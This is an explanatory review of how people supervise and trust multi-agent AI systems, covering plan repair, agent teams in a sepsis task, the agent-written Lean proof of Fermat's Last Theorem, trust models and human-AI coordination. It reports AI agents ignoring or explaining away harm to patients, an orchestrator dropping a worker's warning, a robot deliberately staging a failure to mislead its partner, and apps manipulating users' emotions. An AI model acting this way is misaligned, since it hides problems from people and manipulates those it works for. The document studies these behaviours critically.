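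*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* compared two ways for a language model to repair a plan: rewriting all of it or only a selected part. The comparison was run in software on 1,150 faulty plans, each with a written repair instruction. Whole-plan rewrites left between 97% and 100% of the steps outside the selected part unchanged, depending on the kind of repair. When the model rewrote only the selected part, without seeing the rest, it left all the other steps unchanged. But for arithmetic problems, plans repaired this way gave the right answer only 54.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for whole-plan rewrites. Showing the model the full plan while it rewrote only the selected part raised the 54.5% to 65.7%.

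The gap was especially large when the repair needed a new step (12.8% against 86.0%). A new step has to take results from some agents and pass them to others, and a model that sees only one part lacks the information to choose which ones. When the repair only reworded one step's task, correcting that part alone worked slightly better (90.0% against 86.0%). This suggests, as a rough rule, that a correction should go to one worker if it stays within that worker's task, and to the orchestrator if it changes what the agents pass to each other.

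The same paper, from May 2026, describes how people plan with such a system. Thirteen volunteers from an industrial research lab, all daily users of language models, each worked on eight questions that needed several agents, such as finding the distance between two players' birthplaces. Four specialist agents handled search, code, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Every question came with a plan, drawn as a graph of steps, that could contain errors. Participants could edit the graph by hand, write to the planner, run single steps and read each step's log.

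For half of the questions, participants also had a tool for giving feedback on a selected part of the plan and another for merging or splitting steps automatically. Plans made with only the basic tools were slightly better, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Automatic merging and splitting was less tiring than editing by hand, and feedback on a selected part took fewer messages. Most people wrote to the planner for broad changes and then fixed details themselves. They saw asking for a rewrite of the whole plan as easy but risky, like "rolling a dice".

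Of the participants' 178 messages, 169 told the planner what to change, and only nine described what was wrong and asked for a correction. So participants mostly diagnosed problems themselves, which requires careful reading. Ten of the 13 inspected the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early and used the errors as a guide. Later in their sessions, though, participants increasingly accepted plausible results without checking them, and their trust in the automatic editing tools grew. The study took each person 70 to 171 minutes, and the participants were unusually experienced. If they checked less within that time, ordinary users with no researcher in the room will probably do so sooner.

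### What the orchestrator leaves out

Many systems show the user only the final answer or a short list of steps. Suppose an orchestrator sends five worker agents to research five suppliers. One worker cannot open the current price list, uses last year's, and notes this in its report. The orchestrator leaves this warning out of its table of five prices, so the table looks complete. The warning is still in the worker's log, but the user has no reason to open that log rather than the other four. If each hand-over between agents preserves such a warning 80% of the time, two hand-overs preserve it 64% of the time and three preserve it 51% of the time.

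A user who knows that the comparison is wrong still has to find the agent responsible. One agent wrote the table where the error shows up, but another agent introduced it. Separate logs for each agent help, as does the option to rerun a single step. In a 2025 study of 127 multi-agent systems, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest step where a correction would have turned the failure into a success. They asked language models to find it in the logs of failed runs. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer models probably do better.

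Better reading will not help when the definition doesn't single out one agent. Suppose one worker reports prices with tax and another without, and each followed its instructions. Changing either report would have made the comparison right, and so would a clearer instruction from the orchestrator. Blaming the worker that reported first would be arbitrary.

### Problems that no agent takes on

Sometimes each agent does its own part and nobody checks the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. No people took part, but anyone who delegates to such a team has to rely on work they don't observe.

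In one task, the agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% meant treating at least 27, for an average cost of at least 1,445 dollars. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which one to give up.

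Single agents tended to protect patients more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points with the other models. A user therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how the team did on a different task.

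Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used this term in 1968 for people's tendency to help less in an emergency when they think others could. The agents in the teams tested the finished software less often. When they found that it would miss patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. They were partly being obedient, since each programmer had instructions for one part and stayed within them.

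The statistics support this explanation for the sepsis task. Once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it, 84% of the gap disappeared. But a language model judged these behaviours from the agents' transcripts. Although it had to quote evidence, it had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements. The link was much weaker in the news task.

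More communication did not reliably help. Group chats helped some models on one task, and having agents review each other's work did little, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. With both measures, teams came close to single agents in nearly every case. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6 on the news task, where the team still fell 8 points short.

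A user can copy these measures by making one agent responsible for the whole result and putting the limits in writing. The experiment also used goals that could not both be met, and nobody told the agents which mattered more. The person who sets such goals is better placed to choose between them, and if they don't choose, one of the agents will, perhaps without telling them.

### When the agents agree

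Users may take comfort when several agents give the same answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an agent gets such questions right 80% of the time. If three agents agree and their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98.5\%.$$

If the agents run on the same model and have read the same web page, they may always be wrong at the same time, and then their agreement is no more reliable than a single answer, at 80%. Real teams fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors, and the user usually doesn't know where.

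People also conform to groups for social reasons. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated the test with small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Adults did not conform to the robots, but children aged seven to nine often did. The children's accuracy fell from 87% when alone to 75% with the robots, and about three quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

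Agents that can argue seem to affect adults as well. In 2024 Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one agent or several. People who talked to several agents felt more social pressure, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. The content of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the additional shift came from the apparent number of supporters.

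Five approving reviews from a team of agents can therefore be more persuasive than they deserve to be. The user can ask for each agent's answer before it has seen the others', use agents built on different models, and count how many separate sources the answers rest on. The arithmetic supports these steps but does not show that they would reduce the social pressure. People also sometimes trust agents too little, because one agent's mistake can lower their trust in the others.

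### Eleven days without reading the proof

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic published the proof in September. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, and the agents translated a version of his argument into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read them all.

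One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the agents, as part of a small team. According to Anthropic, the mathematical input from people consisted of occasional instructions from Peng such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They did, however, make several decisions that the result depended on:

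- They chose the theorem and fixed its exact statement.
- They changed how the agents worked together. In early attempts the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating well, so the team moved them to a platform called Prove2Me.
- They occasionally changed what the agents should do first.
- They decided which checks the proof had to pass.

Prove2Me did much of what a supervisor would otherwise do. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab where Peng and others built it, describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent could look up which pieces were still open. The agents did not have to ask Peng what to do next, so the time he spent on each one, the interaction time in the fan-out formula, was close to zero.

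Reviews by agents and proof checking in Lean replaced reading. Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another caught the error by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. These reviews mostly saved effort, since Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement but agents could have spent days looking for one.

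Lean checked the proof, which guarantees that the proof establishes its statement but not that the statement is the one people meant. Anthropic therefore rebuilt the whole proof outside the platform and ran a program that compared the final statement with a reference version. A second, independently written checker also accepted every part of the proof. A person who wants to be sure the theorem is true can read the one-line statement and rely on the checkers for the proof.

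The agents themselves were careful to keep this distinction between a mark on the platform and a finished check. When an excited team member asked whether the whole theorem was now formal, an agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

Checking that a result is true is only one reason to read a proof. In its own assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude called the result "not readable as mathematics". The released files have no comments, and many statements are repeated across files. When a new version of Lean came out, 26% of the proof files changed, and most of those needed individual repair. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though he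 thinks it shows a lot about what formalisation can now do.

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with less supervision. A team of one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*).

| | September proof | November repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the theorem?** | People | People |
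| **Who broke it into parts?** | The agents | Anthropic supplied 60 statements, and the lead divided up the work |
| **Who set priorities?** | Mostly the agents, sometimes Peng | The lead |
| **How did agents share their progress?** | Prove2Me | A shared database, which they organised themselves |
| **What checked the proof?** | Lean and several later checks | Lean, through an automatic grader |

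The second team had an easier job because it also received a sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. This time the harness, rather than a person, encouraged the lead, with 19 automatic reminders of how much time was left. The agents worked in isolated environments without internet access, a program checked each command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions. People had set limits on the agents in advance instead of watching them work.

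Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean. Teams could have tested the sepsis software on patient records but often did not, and no test could have determined how many missed patients the savings justified. For the supplier comparison, a program could fetch every quoted price again and flag any that differed. It would catch prices taken from last year's list, but it would not find a sixth supplier that all the workers had missed.

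## Trust and emotion

When a dispatcher leaves a robot to work alone, it is usually because she trusts it. Researchers mostly follow John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is an action, such as accepting an agent's answer or letting it do the job.

Trust is one of several causes of reliance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that an action reveals trust only when the whole situation is considered. A dispatcher may leave a robot she doubts alone because she has eleven others to watch, and a nurse may carry the samples himself because he wants the walk, even though he trusts the robot completely.

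Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an agent and how reliable the agent is. Suppose a pharmacist checks 100 prescriptions with an agent's help, 80 of them routine and 20 unusual. The agent judges 95% of the routine ones and 50% of the unusual ones correctly. Working alone, the pharmacist judges 85% of the routine ones and 80% of the unusual ones correctly.

| | Routine (80) | Unusual (20) | Total correct |
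|---|---|---|---|
| **Always accepts the agent's answer** | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| **Never accepts it** | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| **Accepts it for routine cases only** | 76 | 16 | 92 |

The pharmacist loses six correct answers by over-relying on the agent and eight by under-relying on it. Even if he correctly believes that the agent is right 86% of the time, he still loses the six if he applies that belief to every prescription, so he also needs to know which kinds of prescriptions the agent is more likely to get wrong.

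People don't seem to judge an AI's accuracy separately for each task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed separately for each task. Each additional 10 points in a person's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. Within a task, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the answers warranted a rise from 50% to 70%, a typical participant would have reached about 60%. Whether people accepted an answer depended mainly on these estimates, so a mistaken belief from one task could lead to bad decisions in another.

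Trust may change faster after a failure. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes people who first assume that automation is perfect and lose trust quickly once it errs. One pilot thought that a single mistake by a ground collision avoidance system would make most pilots switch it off. According to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), when an agent acts, for example by sending an email, the user has to judge both whether the email is correct and whether the agent should have sent one at all.

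### One faulty agent among several

A person who works with several agents can judge each on its own record, which researchers call component-specific trust. The person can also treat the agents as a unit, which is called system-wide trust, and then one agent's errors lower trust in all of them.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had an automatic aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect also appeared with four and eight gauges when only one was unreliable, so it isn't limited to systems where the faulty aid is half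 the total.

One agent's errors can also reduce people's trust in the other agents they supervise. In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), participants oversaw four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or hostile. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the other three as less trustworthy, even though those three were always right and participants received performance information. They also checked more images, took longer over them and made more mistakes.

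System-wide trust is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is good at some task (95% accurate) and a 10% chance that it is bad (50% accurate), so she expects it to be right 90.5% of the time. One agent built on the model makes an error. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is bad rises to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 53\%,$$

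and her expectation for every other agent built on it should fall to about 71%. If the agents had nothing in common, it should stay at 90.5%. Users of LLM agents often don't know which case they are in. The drones in the experiment by Walliser and colleagues were closer to the second case, because participants could see that three of them never erred.

A swarm is harder to judge because its members depend on one another. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm the more of its members were degraded, even after allowing for how well the swarm found its targets. People may have misjudged how well the swarm was performing, or reasonably worried about how it would perform next.

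Giving the agents separate identities may keep distrust from spreading, though the evidence is less encouraging than it first looks. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house and half had a differently voiced one for each room. Everything worked perfectly at first. Then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100:

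| | Living room, before → after | Other three rooms, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **One voice** | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| **Four voices** | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only in the room with the failure, as Lopez and colleagues had predicted. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues interpreted this as system-wide trust, because the failure affected opinions of lights that worked. But those lights worked every time, so a rating of 65 was better calibrated than one of 42, and people with one voice ended up with more accurate ratings. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often people used the assistants. Most earlier studies also put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which makes it harder to track each agent separately.

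Distrust of an AI system that fails can spread to unrelated AI systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either an AI or a human. In one version, Ezal deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Readers of that version thought worse of AIs in general if Ezal was an AI, but no worse of humans in general if Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than they see humans. In their first experiment, which compared chatbot assistants with human assistants, negative judgements spread about equally to both groups, so the double standard appeared only when people judged all AIs or all humans. Both experiments concern moral judgements of an invented case.

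Blame spreads less easily from humans to AI than from AI to humans. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people judged a human expert who worked with AI support. When the expert made an error, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI and in the pair did not change significantly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues want every study to specify whether it measured trust in the AI, the human colleagues, the mixed team or the organisation behind it.

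Language models can show a similar pattern when they check one another's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that after one agent had failed, some models also began to re-check agents that had never failed. Failures close together caused more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. Each model had only ten runs with failures, so the differences between models are uncertain.

### Estimating trust and acting on the estimate

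If an agent could estimate how much a person trusts it, it could correct trust that is too high or too low. Asking the person after every task would interrupt the work, so researchers try to infer trust from events. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use only the robot's record of successes and failures. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, summarise the person's good and bad experiences, and the predicted trust is

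$$\hat{t} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

A success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$ and a failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with $w^s = 20$ and $w^f = 50$, so a failure counts for more than a success, as it does with most people. If $\alpha = 80$ and $\beta = 20$, trust is $80/100 = 0.8$. One success raises it to $100/120 \approx 0.83$. One failure lowers it to $80/150 \approx 0.53$, and the robot then needs ten successes in a row to get back to 0.8.

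For a robot that succeeds with probability $r$, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r w^s}{r w^s + (1-r) w^f}.$$

With these weights and a robot that is right 90% of the time, such a person's trust settles at about 0.78 with experience. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, it is permanently too low. Only someone who weighs successes and failures equally ends up at the robot's actual reliability, $r$.

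The model learns each person's weights from their trust ratings during training and from the ratings of earlier users. Guo and Yang tested it on data from 39 people who searched for threats with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its predictions had a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. One weakness is that its final trust value depends only on the number of successes and failures, whereas other experiments found that early failures reduce trust more than late ones.

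People in a team also hear about robots from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of model so that a person's trust in a robot shifts towards a colleague's. It assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully, which is less likely if they compete for the same robots.

An estimate of trust is useful only if it changes what somebody does. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built it into a robot arm that clears a table. When the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. Stepping in earns the team 0 points. If the arm clears a plastic bottle the team earns 1, and dropping the bottle costs nothing. A wine glass earns 3, but a broken one costs 9. Letting the arm take the glass is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success $p$ satisfies

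$$3p - 9(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 75\%.$$

The robot arm cannot observe trust, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates it when the person intervenes or chooses not to. It then plans the whole sequence of objects to earn the most points. It cleared the bottles first and reached for the glass once the person had seen it succeed. An arm that did not account for trust went for the glass at once, and people with little trust stopped it. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 beside a real robot, people intervened significantly less often with the trust-aware arm. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary.

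The plan changes if the robot is bad with glasses, for example if it succeeds 60% of the time. The team then loses 1.8 points on average when the robot tries, but a person who trusts it too much will not step in. Chen and colleagues found that the best plan sometimes has the robot drop a bottle on purpose to lower that trust. The drop loses 1 point, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person take over the glass more than about 56% of the time. A person who knew the drop was deliberate would learn nothing from it about how well the robot handles glasses.

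*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes the more modest aim of keeping trust sufficient for the task in search missions and similar work. Robots would track signs of trust during the mission and adapt their behaviour. They would also hand over decisions that require a value judgement, so that a person remains responsible for them. The framework leaves open how a robot should recognise such decisions.

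### Reading surprise from brain signals

Researchers might be able to measure trust with sensors instead of asking people. Guo and Yang cite one group that used brain activity and skin conductance to classify people as trusting or distrusting, and another that used eye movements. Guo and Yang object that these sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise.

Surprise at an error is a more specific signal than trust. When a person sees a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic change in voltage within about half a second. Electrodes on the scalp can record this change, called the error-related potential. In 2008 Pierre Ferrez and José del R. Millán had five people give commands to an interface that sometimes carried out the wrong one. Their software recognised 79.2% of the errors and 83.5% of the correct responses from a single reading of each.

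At those rates, the software's alarms are less reliable for a robot that makes few errors than for one that makes many. If a robot makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions, the software catches about 40 of them but also raises false alarms on about 157 of the 950 correct actions. Only about one alarm in five is then real, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would usually stop unnecessarily.

In 2018, Joseph DelPreto, Daniela Rus and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined brain signals with muscle signals. Seven untrained people supervised a robot that chose one of several targets for drilling. A brain signal could stop the robot, and the person then directed it to the right target with hand gestures. The share of correct choices rose from about 70% to more than 97%. Much of that gain came from the gestures, which don't require electrodes on the head.

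The method also requires matching each reaction to the event that caused it. This is simple when one robot moves at a known moment, but a dispatcher watching twelve robots could be surprised by any of them, or by a colleague. Brain signals also will not reveal errors that people overlook, because a person has to notice an error to be surprised by it.

### Frustration, attachment and motivation

*Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (2023) separates cognitive trust, which comes from judging someone's competence and integrity, from emotional trust, which comes from a bond. Rice and colleagues found signs of the emotional side when they asked 94 people to imagine a flight. About half were told that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the masks, autopilot, landing gear and other devices less than those who imagined an uneventful flight. Rice and colleagues tested whether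 age, income, fear of flying and other characteristics explained the loss of trust in devices that had not failed. Only how negatively people said they feel when automation fails predicted it, accounting for 21% of the variation, and for 18% in a second study about a rental car. However, people who dislike failures more may give harsher ratings in general, and none of the participants dealt with a real device.

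The evidence is mixed on whether people resent a machine that takes decisions away from them. In 2015 Matthew Gombolay and colleagues varied how much say people had in dividing work between themselves, a human colleague and a robot. When participants could not have both, they preferred an efficient team to a role in the scheduling. However, this was a laboratory task with little at stake, and nobody had a decision reversed, which is probably more annoying than never having had the choice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A small amount of control may therefore prevent much of the frustration.

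Attachment to a robot may make people reluctant to risk it. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists, some of whom named their robots and felt sad or angry when one was destroyed. They said this did not affect their decisions. But the robots are there to take the risk of being blown up in place of a person, so even a brief reluctance to send a robot could be dangerous, and interviews are a poor way to detect it.

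Loss of motivation is better documented. In a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Helene Cymek and colleagues, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half believed that a robot had already checked the boards, and they could see which defects it had marked. On the boards where the robot had missed defects, this group found an average of 3.3 of 5, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about as much of each board, so the first group seems to have paid less attention. Automation bias may explain some of the difference, but people also make less effort when they think that others share the job.

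Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which more than 3,500 people did jobs such as writing a performance review, with or without help from generative AI. AI improved the work. When people then did a different task alone, those who had used AI reported less interest and more boredom than those who had not, and they performed no better. Workers who alternate between working with and without AI may therefore find the work without it duller. The experiments lasted one session, and people may get used to the change over time.

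People can still feel good while working with AI. In a 2025 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Procter & Gamble, 776 professionals developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those using AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration than people working alone without it. The AI was a chatbot that answered when they wrote to it. People might feel quite different working with an agent that does the interesting part itself, but neither study tested that. People's feelings also don't always match the results. In the colouring game, noisy bots helped groups although players were less satisfied with them.

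### Emotional displays and their misuse

Agents can also influence people by showing emotions. Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch reported in 2011 that people who negotiated with a computer agent conceded more when it expressed anger than when it expressed happiness. The effect was the same whether the emotion appeared as text or on a face. The participants knew they were dealing with a computer.

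One explanation is that people treat an emotion as information about what the other side wants. Anger, for example, suggests that an offer is far from acceptable. In a 2014 study, de Melo, Gratch and colleagues found that people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with an agent that smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting them than with one whose expressions suggested the opposite goals. The meaning of a smile depends on the outcome it follows, which also fits de Melo and Terada's finding that joy can reduce or restore the bias against machines. An agent with a permanently cheerful face therefore gives people very little information.

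An agent that can tell how people feel, or change it, can also exploit them. Software that detects a tired reviewer could suggest a break, or it could submit its riskiest request at that moment. If its training rewards approvals, it could learn to exploit the reviewer's tiredness without anyone intending it. Some commercial companion apps already exploit users' emotions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how the most popular ones responded when users said goodbye, and more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In their experiments, such replies kept people in the conversation, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

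Defenders of emotionally responsive agents can say that the goal is at fault. Companion apps profit from longer conversations, whereas Chen and colleagues' robot shared its points with the person and dropped the bottle to save the glass. A shared goal makes exploitation less likely, but the robot still misled its partner about what it could do. Its designers had an excuse because the arm could not speak, but an LLM agent can tell the person that it breaks four glasses in ten.

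One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. A warning about glasses would still work, but a staged accident would not. The test does not catch everything, since De Melo's negotiators gave way to anger even though they knew a computer was producing it.

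## Agents that can work with unfamiliar people

People build trust in an agent through experience, but they often have to work with unfamiliar agents. For example, a temporary nurse on her first shift and the hospital's robots have never worked together. Agents that cooperate almost perfectly with each other can do very badly with people who are new to them.

Agents usually fail with unfamiliar partners because they learned by self-play, in which copies of one agent practise together and keep whatever raises their joint score. In the corridor game, two copies might learn to step left and then pass every time. A second designer, using the same method, might get two copies that always step right. Both designers measure a perfect score, but an agent from the first pair gets stuck when it meets one from the second. If training settles on left or right by chance, agents from different training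 runs do no better than walkers who toss a coin.

Self-play works very well in competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success does not carry over to cooperation with people. In a contest between two players, the opponent's mistakes help the agent. In one of their examples, an agent expects 3 points against perfect play and gets 7 when the person plays badly. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1, because it counted on the person to make the best move.

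The card game Hanabi allows much stranger conventions than left and right. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of tokens on a hint about the colour or number of a partner's cards. The team scores up to 25 points by playing five colours in order from 1 to 5, and a third mistake ends the game. Some self-play agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained with a strong self-play method averaged 23.97 points with themselves but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same method.

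### The partners an agent will meet

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with partners whom an agent has not trained with or met. The agent usually has to learn what they are like while working with them. Hu and colleagues defined a narrower problem, zero-shot coordination, in which several designers build agents separately and the agents then play together with no time to learn about each other. Each designer can assume that the other designers are also preparing for strangers, but cannot assume this about a person, who may expect a partner to play the way her friends do. Strictly speaking, a first meeting between a person and an agent is therefore ad hoc teamwork, although many later papers call it zero-shot coordination.

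Write $J(\pi, \pi')$ for the expected joint reward when an agent with policy $\pi$ works with a partner whose policy is $\pi'$. Self-play maximises $J(\pi, \pi)$. An agent for strangers should instead solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim P}\big[J(\pi, \pi')\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of partners it will meet. Suppose 70% of the people in a corridor step right. Self-play rates "always left" and "always right" as equally perfect, but with these people they score 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that can wait a moment, see which side the person chooses and match it could score close to 1.

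Training takes millions of practice games, and nobody can hire a representative sample of people to play them, so designers have to replace $P$ with something else.

### Practising with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it, as often as they can before time runs out. The researchers then took three steps:

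1. They recorded pairs of people playing, 12 to 17 games in each of five kitchens.
2. They trained a network to predict a person's next action in each situation, which gave them an imitation player.
3. They let a new agent practise with the imitation and learn by reinforcement whatever earned the pair the most points.

Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the imitation outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents went only one way round and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the other.

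The advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the imitation player could not do. The imitation was also poor in two of the kitchens, and a new kitchen would need new recordings.

### Practising with many different partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a set of artificial partners, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point, and kept three versions of each: untrained, half trained and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game. The 32 agents can settle on different conventions, so the new agent cannot rely on any single one. The less trained versions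 stand in for people who are still learning the game. Because the frozen partners never adjust, the new agent has to adapt to them.

In the test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with a mix of agents. People delivered the most soup when paired with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, and they preferred it to the self-play agent, to an agent that had practised with an imitation player, and to one that had learned in a group. Training the agent without the less trained partners reduced its deliveries with an imitation player from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

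Practice partners prepare an agent only for the differences among them, and all 96 of Fictitious Co-Play's partners had learned from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the pot anyway, which produced worthless mixed soup. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) widened the range of conventions among the practice partners. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with its agent than with an expert human partner, which no other agent in the test achieved.

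### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues tried to keep agents from forming private conventions. Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, since copies of the same agent can always agree on which. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out. Removing the wall was the equivalent choice in the lamp game that Hayler and colleagues gave to language models, because it earned less than a right guess but needed no agreement.

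Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed, finds such options by shuffling labels that don't matter. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave a game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi, and let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the two players' parts of a policy. Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Each copy of the agent sees the colours randomly swapped in every game. If one copy uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", the other may see blue or green, so the code fails and the agents learn not to use it.

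With Other-Play, the average score between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 in a version that also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with that version and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost 45% of those games by making three mistakes. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of games that way. Hu and colleagues still counted the points scored in lost games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of its own training, so a good score with other agents did not guarantee a good score with people.

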